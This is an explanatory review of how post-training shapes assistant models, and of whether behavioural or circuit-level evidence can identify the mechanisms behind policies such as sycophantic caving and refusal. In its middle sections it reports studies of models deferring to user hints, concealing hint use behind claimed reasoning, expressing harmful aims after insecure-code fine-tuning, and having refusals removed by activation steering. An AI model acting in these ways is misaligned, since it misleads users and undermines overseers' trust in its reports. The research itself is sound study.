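# Behavioural and circuit-level explanations of trained assistant models, and whether mechanisms recur across model families

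## Assistant policies, training stages and circuits

An assistant model is a language model that a developer has trained beyond text prediction to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The extra training produces regular ways of responding, one of which appears in a simple test. A model correctly answers C to a multiple-choice question. The tester repeats the question, adding a sentence from the user, "I think the answer is B", and the model switches to B. The added sentence contains no evidence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, call such a sentence a *cue* and the switch *caving*. The assistants they tested caved at rates from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of cue.

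An *assistant policy* is the regular way a trained assistant maps a conversation to a kind of response, such as agreeing, refusing or correcting. Giving in to a hint is one policy, and declining to help with a weapon is another. Anyone who can query a model can observe its policies from its outputs. It is much harder to find out which computation inside the network produces a policy, and whether the same computation produces it in another developer's model.

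### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with *pretraining*. The developer sets the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its computation) at random, then adjusts them so that the network gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It reports 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, over 95% of it from the web, followed by a shorter "mid-training" phase on selected material. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. But the pool from which Walsh and colleagues drew their mid-training data includes 17 billion tokens of instruction examples, so even a base model has probably trained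 on a good deal of assistant-like text.

All training after pretraining is called *post-training*, and it usually runs in stages. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete post-training pipeline in *Tülu 3* and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models.

Lambert and colleagues' pipeline begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, still one token at a time. The data contain 939,344 prompts, about 111,000 of which concern safety or requests the model should not comply with. When they retrained the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model without the safety prompts, its average score on six safety benchmarks fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed.

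Next comes *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which works from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Four models each write a response, and GPT-4o rates each one from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The top-rated response becomes the preferred one, $y_c$, and a randomly chosen lower-rated one becomes the rejected one, $y_r$. For any response $y$ to the prompt $x$, let $r(y) = \pi_\theta(y|x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The ratio is above 1 if the stage has made that response more probable. Training then maximises the average of

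$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_c) - \log r(y_r)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the ratios count. The expression grows as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with their starting probabilities. It can grow even when both lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that also divides each term by the response's length, which counteracts a bias towards long answers.

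The last stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Many developers take the reward from a second network that has learned to predict which response a judge would prefer. Lambert and colleagues used a program that checks the answer instead, and they call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They ran it on roughly 30,000 prompts, made up of mathematics problems and instructions such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". The quantity to maximise is

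$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

where $v$ is 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and the KL term measures how far the model's response probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model.

All of these objectives depend only on the input text and the probabilities of the output text, so training can make any change to the weights that improves the score. A developer can therefore know exactly what a stage optimised without knowing what it changed inside the network.

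### Comparing a model with its own earlier versions

A *checkpoint* is the saved weights of a model at one point in its training. Most developers release only the last one, sometimes with the base model. Lambert and colleagues released a checkpoint after every stage, at three model sizes, so that other researchers can test the same prompts before and after each stage. For the 8B model, the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 12.4% after SFT, 33.5% after DPO and 34.5% after RL, so almost all of the gain came at the DPO stage. Over the same stages, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.2% to 84.3% to 87.6%, while the safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5. Small differences between stages need caution because each public checkpoint comes from a single training run. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on the 70B model with three random seeds, the overall average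 ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

OLMo 2 provides a second such pipeline. Walsh and colleagues applied the Tülu 3 recipe to their own base models and released the data, the code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. More chains have since become available, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists complete sequences from base to final model for OLMo 2 at four sizes, OLMo 3, and Zephyr, which starts from a Mistral base.

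The labels on such checkpoints can be misleading. *Coopshift* (2026) compares a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint from each of seven lineages. "Aligned" means DPO in four lineages and reinforcement learning in the other three. In the InternLM2 lineage, the obvious candidate for the base model had received additional pretraining and was not the parent of the SFT model. A researcher who compared those two would have mistaken the effect of different pretraining for an effect of SFT.

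### Inside the network

Nearly all current assistants are *transformers*. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and keeps a vector for each one (4,096 numbers long in OLMo 2 7B), which it updates layer by layer. The vector at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model produces its answer from the vector at the last token (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). In the opening example, the "B" in the user's remark can therefore affect the answer only if some component carries information from that remark to the last token, directly or through tokens in between.

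Researchers call the running vector at each token the *residual stream*, because every component adds its output to it and overwrites nothing. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The residual stream enters the layer as $x_i$. Each attention head $h$ adds a contribution $\Delta_h$, and the result is $x_i^{\text{mid}}$. The feed-forward block (MLP) then takes $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ as input and adds its own contribution. Because the final state is a sum of contributions, an experimenter can remove or replace one without changing the network's weights.

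An *attention head* moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It compares a "query" vector, computed from the current token, with a "key" vector from each available token, and weights each token by how well the two match. It then adds the weighted mix of those tokens' "value" vectors to the current token's stream. OLMo 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. A *feed-forward block* works on one token at a time, so it can transform information already in that token's stream but cannot bring in information from other tokens. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final token into *logits*, one score per possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

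### A worked example: who gets the drink?

English speakers complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task *indirect object identification* and tried to find the heads responsible. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names. The correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average, and the model favoured the correct name 99.3% of the time.

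They were looking for a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. The basic tool for finding one is *activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention. For this task, researchers run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, then on a version with three unrelated names, and record one head's output in the second run. They then rerun the original sentence with that head's output replaced by the recorded one. If the preference for "Mary" shrinks, the head was passing on something that the prediction depended on.

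Wang and colleagues mainly used a narrower version, path patching, in which the replaced output reaches only chosen later components. This let them separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads, and they traced the computation backwards from the logits. A few late heads copy a name from the sentence to the output, and they attend mostly to "Mary". Four heads in earlier layers produce that preference by changing the copying heads' queries so that they attend less to "John". Those four rely on heads that act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. The whole circuit has 26 heads. With the activations of all other heads held at an average, it reproduced 87% of the logit difference, a measure known as *faithfulness*.

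Wang and colleagues' result on indirect object identification covers only attention heads. They left the feed-forward blocks running throughout, and the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all of these blocks after the first layer. Even so, their work made the task standard in circuit discovery, where Chen and colleagues describe it as the most widely used.

The same operation also applies to assistants. Gupta and colleagues started with the prompt containing the cue "I think the answer is B", replaced an attention head's output at the last token with its output on the prompt without the cue, and counted how many answers switched by the cue went back to the correct option. Laubrock put internal states from a base model into the SFT model trained from it to find where in the prompt a change due to training takes effect.

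### What it does, how it does it, and with which parts

The drink sentence also helps to keep apart kinds of explanation that are easy to run together.

A *behavioural* explanation describes what the model does and under which conditions. In 99.3% of cases, the model completes these sentences with the name that is not the subject of the last clause. An *algorithmic* explanation gives a procedure. Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds all the names so far, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. An *implementation* explanation identifies the components that carry out the procedure, here the 26 heads and the routes between them.

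Different procedures can produce the same behaviour. A model that always repeated the first name in the sentence would also output "Mary" here, and would fail only when the names were swapped. But a proposed procedure can predict behaviour that nobody has tested. If the model works by dropping repeated names, an extra mention of Mary should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

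This division follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that one can study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical machinery. These levels fit language models well, with two differences. A behavioural description covers less than Marr's computational level, because it records what the model does but not why that would be the right thing to compute. Marr also used "implementation" to mean neurons or hardware, whereas here it means heads, blocks and weights, and the chips that run the model hardly matter.

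In the opening example, "the model switches to B when the user suggests B" is a behavioural description. Several procedures could produce that behaviour. For example, the network might copy the letter the user mentioned, or it might combine the user's opinion with its own estimate of each option. Which attention heads implement the procedure is a separate question, and the answer for one model may not hold for another.

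### Families, bases and recipes

A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and a pretraining lineage, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma or OLMo. Models in a family need not share weights. For example, the 7B, 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2 share data and design, but they differ in size and each was trained from its own random initialization. A *training recipe* is the data, objectives and order of stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In this reference, an assistant belongs to the family of its base model even if an outside group trained it with its own recipe, so Tülu-3-8B belongs to the Llama family.

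When two assistants share a base model, a mechanism found in both may simply be inherited from pretraining. Tülu-3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, were made by applying different post-training recipes to the same base, so each attention head in one started post-training with the same weights as its counterpart in the other. The OLMo 3 family includes more models that share a base. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a variant that skips SFT and DPO and applies RL directly to the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints at the 7B size: the base, three from a reasoning line, three from an ordinary instruction line and six from RL alone.

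Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, by contrast, were pretrained separately. The fifth head of layer 12 in one model has no inherent connection to the fifth head of layer 12 in the other, so researchers have to match components by what they do. Inherited weights therefore cannot explain a mechanism that recurs in both models. The post-training recipe is only roughly the same for the two. Walsh and colleagues found that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Llama version, and they gave the 13B model two extra rounds of RL. The base model also affects the result a good deal. When Lambert and colleagues applied the same SFT data to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the models scored 31.5% and 49.4%, respectively, on a benchmark of competition mathematics.

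Gupta and colleagues study six "model families and training recipes", namely Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, OLMo-2, Mistral/Zephyr and Tulu-3. Since Tulu-3 starts from a Llama base, a mechanism present in all six would have recurred across five separately pretrained families, not six.

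## What behavioural evidence arranged by stage can show

This report uses *stage-structured behavioural evidence* to mean measurements of a model's outputs that researchers order by training stage, or explain by a supposed sequence of processing steps, without testing the components involved. For example, researchers with a series of training checkpoints can put the same questions to each one and plot how often it refuses or agrees. If they have only the finished assistant, they can still propose that it handles a request in steps, such as recognising the topic and then choosing how to respond.

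The word "stage" can refer to a stage of training or a step in processing. Training stages change the weights over days or weeks, while processing steps happen within a single response and leave the weights unchanged. If a model starts refusing a kind of request after DPO, DPO may have added a refusal step to the computation or only strengthened one that was already there. The outputs would look the same either way.

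### Dating a behaviour

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tracks two behaviours across the base, SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, using prompts that contain a hint towards an answer. The experiment uses the 100 hardest of the questions that all four checkpoints got right at least half the time, so ignorance of the answer is unlikely to explain why a checkpoint took the hint. Hint-following peaked after SFT, then fell at DPO and again at RL. Concealment, where the model follows the hint but presents the answer as the product of its own reasoning, was lowest after SFT, rose at DPO and did not come back down. A single score for "unfaithful" behaviour would have combined two behaviours that changed in opposite directions.

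A comparison like this can show when a behaviour appears, how strong it is at each stage and, if the tester varies the prompts, which formats bring it out. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) varies both extensively, with 13 checkpoints and 40 ways of mentioning an answer option. Each question appears once without any cue and twice in each of the 40 formats, once naming the correct option and once naming a wrong one. That makes 81 prompts per question, or about 92,000 per checkpoint for the 1,140 questions from the MMLU knowledge test. The prompts that name the correct option show how far a model moves towards any option the prompt mentions, right or wrong.

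The stage at which a behaviour appears to change depends on the test, however. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in OLMo 3 7B the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through RL. In the OLMo 3 32B chain, hint-following fell at DPO. Both experiments measure deference to something in the prompt, but they differ in model size and in what they count, so the results don't contradict each other. "Sycophancy arises at DPO" is too loose a summary of either result.

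Behaviour may also follow no consistent trend across training stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up from their SFT data. The habits generally persisted through DPO and RL, but some grew stronger and others weakened, and no simple rule predicted which.

### What else changes between two checkpoints

Suppose refusals increase between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. The preference pairs might contain more refusals among the preferred responses. The DPO objective might have this effect on many datasets, and the learning rate or number of training steps might matter too. The released checkpoints differ in all of these at once, so comparing them can't show which one caused the increase. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists the chains for OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 (a 3B model from Hugging Face), and each stage has its own dataset. SmolLM3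 also has a mid-training stage on reasoning data and uses a preference method called APO where the other two use DPO, so the preference stage is not the same treatment in all three chains.

Separating these causes requires training new models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* does this to isolate the effect of the preference data. OLMo 3's preference set includes 125,000 pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged the responses in another 125,000 pairs. Starting from the SFT model, DPO on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than DPO on the large-versus-small pairs alone. Both runs used the same objective, which suggests that the data caused the difference. The public DPO checkpoint could not have shown this because it was trained on a mixture of both kinds of pairs.

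A stage's effect may also depend on the stages before it. An RL stage that follows DPO starts from the DPO-trained model, so it may change behaviour differently than RL alone would. This is one reason the OLMo 3 variant that goes straight from base model to RL is valuable.

Comparisons with the base model can also mislead because assistants receive their prompts in a *chat template*, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model may have seen few such markers or none. When it gets a multiple-choice question in this format, it may continue with another question or never name an option. The tester will then record no caving, possibly only because the format is unfamiliar to the model. Gupta and colleagues found that most of their base models already followed cues in plain text, and that about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues were enough to produce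 caving in chat format.

The format also matters for finished assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat markers. The model continued the text as if the line came from the code of a Jupyter notebook file, much as a base model might, rather than writing a poem. A fair comparison therefore needs to test every checkpoint with and without chat markers, and to measure the probability of each answer option so that a checkpoint does not fail merely for rambling.

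### Detect, route, generate

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, preprint, March 2026) works from finished models and proposes a sequence of processing steps. It examines how nine open-weight models, eight of them from Chinese laboratories, respond to questions on topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. The models responded very differently to the same questions. In a set of 32 responses per model to Chinese-language prompts, 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers had party propaganda framing, while 88% of GLM-4-9B's were accurate and 59% of Phi-4-mini's were evasive. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 English prompts accurately, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, so missing knowledge cannot explain why it refused questions on Tiananmen in Chinese.

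Frank explains the pattern with three steps. *Detection* means that a linear classifier, or *probe*, can read the sensitive topic from the network's internal state. *Routing* is the learned process that connects a detected topic to a policy, such as answering directly, refusing or giving a slanted account. *Output* is the response. On this view, post-training mostly changes routing and leaves the knowledge in place. Frank's clearest case is Yi-1.5-9B, which refused none of the English prompts even though probes detect political content in its internal state. He takes this as an example of detection without routing.

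The evidence is only partly behavioural. Probes look inside the network, although they need careful controls, since Frank's own probes also separated randomly labelled prompts perfectly. He also intervened on the models. He averaged the difference between activations on sensitive and neutral prompts to get a direction $\hat v$, then changed the internal state $h$ during generation:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

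Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the part of $h$ that lies along $\hat v$, but Frank's sweep on Qwen3-8B used values from 2 to 20. Most refusals persisted at 2, but none did at 8, which reverses the component's sign and makes it seven times its original size. The sweep shows that a large shift along this direction changes the response, but it is weaker evidence that the model's refusals depend on the direction in ordinary use.

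After the intervention, Qwen3-8B no longer refused, but in 39% of 96 responses it described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank reports that the intervention eliminated refusals and produced accurate output in GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini. However, these three models had refused only two to five of 48 prompts before the intervention, and among the 32 responses that human raters coded in each condition, the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17.

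Frank calls the three-step account a descriptive framework and writes that "alternative internal architectures could produce the same observations." For example, a network could hold many separate associations between particular phrases and particular replies, with no shared router. Probes would still detect the topic, and a question could still get one answer in English and another in Chinese.

The evidence for the framework is also limited by its small prompt sets. The probes and directions come from 24 sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls. Frank's separate screen of 46 models, which compared refusals on Chinese topics with refusals on parallel Western ones, shows how badly small sets can mislead. With eight prompts of each kind, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 showed a gap of 88 percentage points, which shrank to 9 with 32 prompts. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from minus 50 to plus 74. The work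 is a single-author preprint, so the framework is best read as a hypothesis about where to look. It makes the testable prediction that interventions on routing will change the response without affecting detection. A month later, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) searched three models for the attention heads that do the routing.

### One character out of many

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic published the persona selection model, which explains assistants at the level of character. To predict text by novelists, politicians and forum users, a base model has to simulate the writers and the people they write about, characters that Marks and colleagues call *personas*. They hold that post-training selects and refines one persona, "the Assistant", and that users mostly interact with this character.

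The formal statement in *the persona selection model* treats training as an update of probabilities. After pretraining, the network has a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude or manipulative. A training example in which the Assistant responds to $x$ with $y$ gives more weight to the versions that would have been likely to respond that way. Read literally, that is Bayes's rule. For a candidate character $c$,

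$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning does only this. They accept that post-training can teach new abilities and that the model sometimes breaks character. They defend the weaker claim that the Assistant's traits are a key determinant of what an AI assistant does.

Much of the evidence is behavioural, and the most striking results involve odd generalisation. Researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, claiming for example that the United States has 38 states. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code expressed a desire to harm humans. Both results make sense if training makes a model more likely to act like a character who would produce the training examples. A person who uses those bird names probably lives in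 the nineteenth century, and a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone's code may be malicious.

Marks and colleagues also compare a finished model with its base model. In their prompt, a coin flip decides between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers (a dice problem) and one it strongly disfavours (planning to poison a city's water supply). The text ends just before the user announces the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the outcome leading to the dice problem 88% of the time and the outcome leading to the poisoning task 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the prompt, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had changed the network's predictions even for the user's words, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it remains a neutral text predictor. The result fits several explanations, including that the Assistant's preferences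 might influence how the network predicts other characters, or that the network might have acquired preferences of its own.

An explanation this flexible could fit any result. In the comments on *the persona selection model* at the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the opposite result on insecure code would have seemed to confirm the explanation just as well, since most people who write insecure code are careless. The reply was that the training examples looked deliberately harmful, and that nobody could have made the bird names fit the opposite result. The reader largely conceded the point about birds but still wanted predictions made in advance. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) comes closer to that standard. It trains models on stories with pairs of characters who behave in opposite ways, then checks which one the assistant behaves like. The assistant adopted the behaviour of the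 character who more resembled an assistant. It did so even when the triggering instruction came in the first message, though less often.

The internal evidence comes from studies of activations. Many use *sparse autoencoders*, which represent each activation as a combination of a few candidate features from a large set. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on the assistant made from it, which suggests that post-training keeps most of the concepts the base model represents. Marks and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found features for sycophancy and sarcasm that respond to human characters in ordinary text. Adding these features to the Assistant's activations made it sycophantic or sarcastic. Marks and colleagues also draw on *The Assistant Axis*, which identifies a direction in activation space that corresponds to how assistant-like the current character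 is. The base models already have this direction. According to that work, post-training moves a model towards one region of the space of personas but ties it there only loosely.

These experiments intervene on the network, so they are stronger evidence than any pattern in outputs. They mainly support the claim that assistants reuse concepts from pretraining, but Marks and colleagues point out a possible bias. Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, and researchers would then find them disproportionately often. Some features appear only in post-trained models, under 1% in one study that Marks and colleagues cite, and these often relate to refusal or to the chat template. Even a small share could matter a great deal for a policy like refusal.

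This behavioural evidence does not establish how the network implements the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has alien goals and only plays the part, which they call the "shoggoth" view after a fictional monster. In between, the network has a "router", a simple learned mechanism that picks which character to run.

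Anthropic's *The persona selection model* summarises a longer post, which gives the example of a model trained to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Pretraining has supplied two characters, Alice, who has knowledge up to 2025, and Bob, who has knowledge only up to 2020. Training could produce a version of Alice who lies about the Olympics, or a switch that makes the model answer those questions as Bob, who truthfully says he does not know. The user sees the same denial either way. Accordingly, Anthropic says in the summary that it is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that they are the whole explanation or will remain a good one as post-training grows.

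### Six models that looked alike

Developers often treat two checkpoints with the same test scores as interchangeable starting points for the next stage. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested that assumption in a preprint of July 2026. They took OLMo-2-1B at an early point in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and made six copies. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text:

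- general web text
- web text from a different filter
- writing about norms and the proper conduct of AI
- safety text, containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

Lu and colleagues then put all six branches through the same SFT, on 100,000 examples that included refusals, and the same DPO, on 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They ran both stages with three random seeds per branch. They counted a response as a refusal if one of ten set phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near its beginning. A trained classifier gave the same label as this crude rule on 97% to 99% of the responses they checked.

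After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, and the two scored within about a point of each other on instruction-following and general ability. DPO then reduced refusals in both branches, since UltraFeedback rewards helpfulness and does nothing to preserve refusal. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch, so the safety branch ended with the higher rate despite starting slightly lower.

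The gap also appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, where the reward does not depend on refusal, and when they repeated the DPO experiment on Pythia-1B, a model from a different family. The table gives the average loss of refusal over three seeds, in percentage points, with standard deviations.

| Experiment | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
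| DPO, OLMo-2-1B | 32.2 ± 0.8 | 24.0 ± 0.1 |
| RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 ± 2.8 | 6.1 ± 3.3 |
| RL on number puzzles | 18.2 ± 1.6 | 10.5 ± 2.4 |
| DPO, Pythia-1B | 25.3 ± 1.6 | 10.5 ± 1.4 |

Lu and colleagues compared the safety branch with each of the other five using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. At the start, after SFT, none of the five differences was significant (p = 0.069 to 0.456). After DPO, four of the five were significant, all with p below 0.02. The exception was the synthetic educational branch (p = 0.59), which, like the safety branch, had kept much of its refusal.

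With only three seeds, however, such a test has little power, so failing to detect a difference does not establish that there is none. Three of the p-values after SFT were below 0.09. An analysis of variance across all six branches at that stage gave F = 3.3, just over the 5% threshold of about 3.1 for six groups of three, so the branches were close but probably not identical. After DPO, F rose to 16.4 (p = 0.00005). The initial differences have little effect on the main comparison, because the safety branch started slightly below the web branch, which cannot explain why it finished higher.

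The order of the training text also mattered. A branch trained on both safety text and filtered web text lost 34.8 points on the XSTest benchmark when the safety text came last and 50.7 when it came first. The effect shrank with more pretraining. The difference in points lost between the web and safety branches was 9.1 when the copies split off at 49 billion tokens and about 0.5 at 4 trillion, near the end of OLMo-2-1B's pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden difference is possible, but not that one this large is common in released models. The match in ability is also less impressive than it sounds, because models this small and this early in training score about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing among four options.

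The branches refused equally often after SFT but differed in how easily further training could remove refusal. The difference must lie in their weights after SFT, since the further training was the same. Lu and colleagues measured refusal with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so a model counts as refusing whether "I cannot" is slightly or much more probable than the alternatives. A small gap in probability takes less training to reverse. The branches could therefore share one mechanism and differ only in its strength, or they might arrive at their refusals through different computations.

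Lu and colleagues looked for an explanation inside one web model and one safety model. DPO had changed the weights of both by almost the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer, so a smaller weight change does not explain why the safety model kept its refusals. A direction that other researchers have linked to refusal did not cleanly separate the two models either, and the mechanism remains unidentified.

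## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

The similar refusal rates of Lu and colleagues' web and safety branches left open whether the two networks refused by the same computation. A longer list of harmful requests might not settle it either. The reason is a short argument:

1. Two networks can compute the same function, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to outputs for every input, and still differ inside.
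2. A behavioural test records outputs for chosen inputs, so any result is equally probable for both networks.
3. Behavioural tests alone therefore cannot show which of the two internal computations a model uses.

Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*: the data leave more than one explanation standing.

Two programs can produce the same outputs through different computations. Suppose one adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another computes 100 × 101 / 2. Both return 5,050, and they would also agree for any other final number. Someone who could only type in numbers and read the answers could not tell which program was running. Seeing the intermediate values would distinguish the programs, because the first passes through 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the second passes through 10,100.

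Some differences between networks that behave the same way are trivial. For example, reordering the units in a feed-forward block, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes. The argument matters when networks differ in ways researchers care about, such as which attention heads carry a user's hint to the final token.

A more ordinary problem is that testers try a limited number of prompts, and two networks that agree on a thousand of them may disagree on the next. Testing more prompts can reveal such disagreements, but it can't reveal different mechanisms in networks that give the same answer to every possible prompt.

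### Octopuses and mammals

Philosophers of mind debated a similar question in the 1960s. Some held that pain is a particular brain state, in the way that water is H2O. Putnam challenged this view in *The Nature of Mental States*, first published in 1967 as *Psychological Predicates*. Mammals feel pain, and Putnam thought octopuses certainly do too. If pain is one physical-chemical state, then mammal, reptile and octopus brains must all be capable of that state, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in it. The same must hold for every other psychological state, so the theory fails if even one, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals.

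Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, other states and behaviour. He described these relations with a table that gives the probabilities of the next state and of each output for each combination of state and input. The table does not specify what the states are made of. Philosophers now call the idea that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state *multiple realisability*.

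Fodor (1974) extended the idea from minds to whole sciences. He argued that psychological theories need not reduce to physical ones just because the subject matter of psychology is part of the subject matter of physics. A law that one kind of psychological situation brings about another can hold across many creatures, even if the physical process connecting the two situations differs in each.

Putnam also wrote that if two systems behave alike, that is some reason to suspect that they have a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect that they are physically similar. For a language model, the functional organisation corresponds roughly to the algorithm, and the physical details to the heads and weights that carry it out. Two assistants that both give in to a user's suggestion may well follow a similar procedure, but their shared behaviour is poor evidence that they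 carry it out with similar heads and weights.

Sober (1999) criticised the argument from multiple realisability against reductionism and identified a reductionist thesis that follows from one of the argument's own premises. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, which summarises part of *The Multiple Realization Book*, sets a demanding standard for multiple realisation, which requires the differences to be incompatible with a brain-based theory of the mind. That standard is also useful for neural networks, because two networks can differ in some physical detail and still fit a single account of how they work.

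### Two models with the same caving curve

As a simplified example, suppose two assistants each cave on any given test prompt with probability 0.20 after SFT, 0.50 after DPO and 0.70 after RL.

In the *old-head model*, an attention head that already carried the user's suggestion after SFT has a stronger effect after each later stage. In the *new-pathway model*, the old head's effect stays the same, and training adds another route from the suggestion to the answer. The table shows one way to get these rates, using log-odds so that the contributions add up. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of caving and the probability of not caving, so a total of zero means a caving rate of 0.50.

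| Model | Contribution to the log-odds of caving | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-head | everything else | −2.94 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Old-head | old head | 1.56 | 2.94 | 3.79 |
| New-pathway | everything else | −2.23 | −2.23 | −2.23 |
| New-pathway | old head | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| New-pathway | new pathway | 0 | 1.39 | 2.23 |

Plotting caving against training stage gives the same curve for both models. DPO strengthened a mechanism that was already present after SFT in the old-head model but not in the new-pathway model, and the curve alone can't distinguish the two cases.

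Suppose the researcher blocks the old head in the RL checkpoint by patching in its output from a prompt without the suggestion. Caving falls from 0.70 to 0.05 in the old-head model, but only to 0.50 in the new-pathway model. A developer who disabled that head to stop caving would therefore mostly fail with the new-pathway model.

The blocking experiment separates these two candidates but does not rule out every alternative. If training had added a new component that sends its signal through the old head, blocking the head would stop that signal, and caving might also fall to 0.05.

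### The price of a claim about mechanism

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of how many trials it takes to tell apart models like these two. It defines a claim as a statement that some quantity, measured on the network's mechanism $\theta$, exceeds a threshold. In the example, the quantity could be how far caving falls when the researcher blocks the old head. A *certificate* is a rule for deciding when to stop testing and assert the claim. It has error level $\alpha$ if it asserts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs.

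The experimenter can choose among several kinds of trial, such as asking a question normally or asking it with a head blocked. For a trial of kind $a$, let $P^a_\theta$ be the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The theory compares them with the probabilities under a rival mechanism $\theta'$ for which the claim is false, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL). This is the average logarithm of how much more probable the true mechanism makes the observed outcome than the rival does, so it measures the evidence that one trial supplies. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. He and colleagues define the *information distance* as

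$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'})$$

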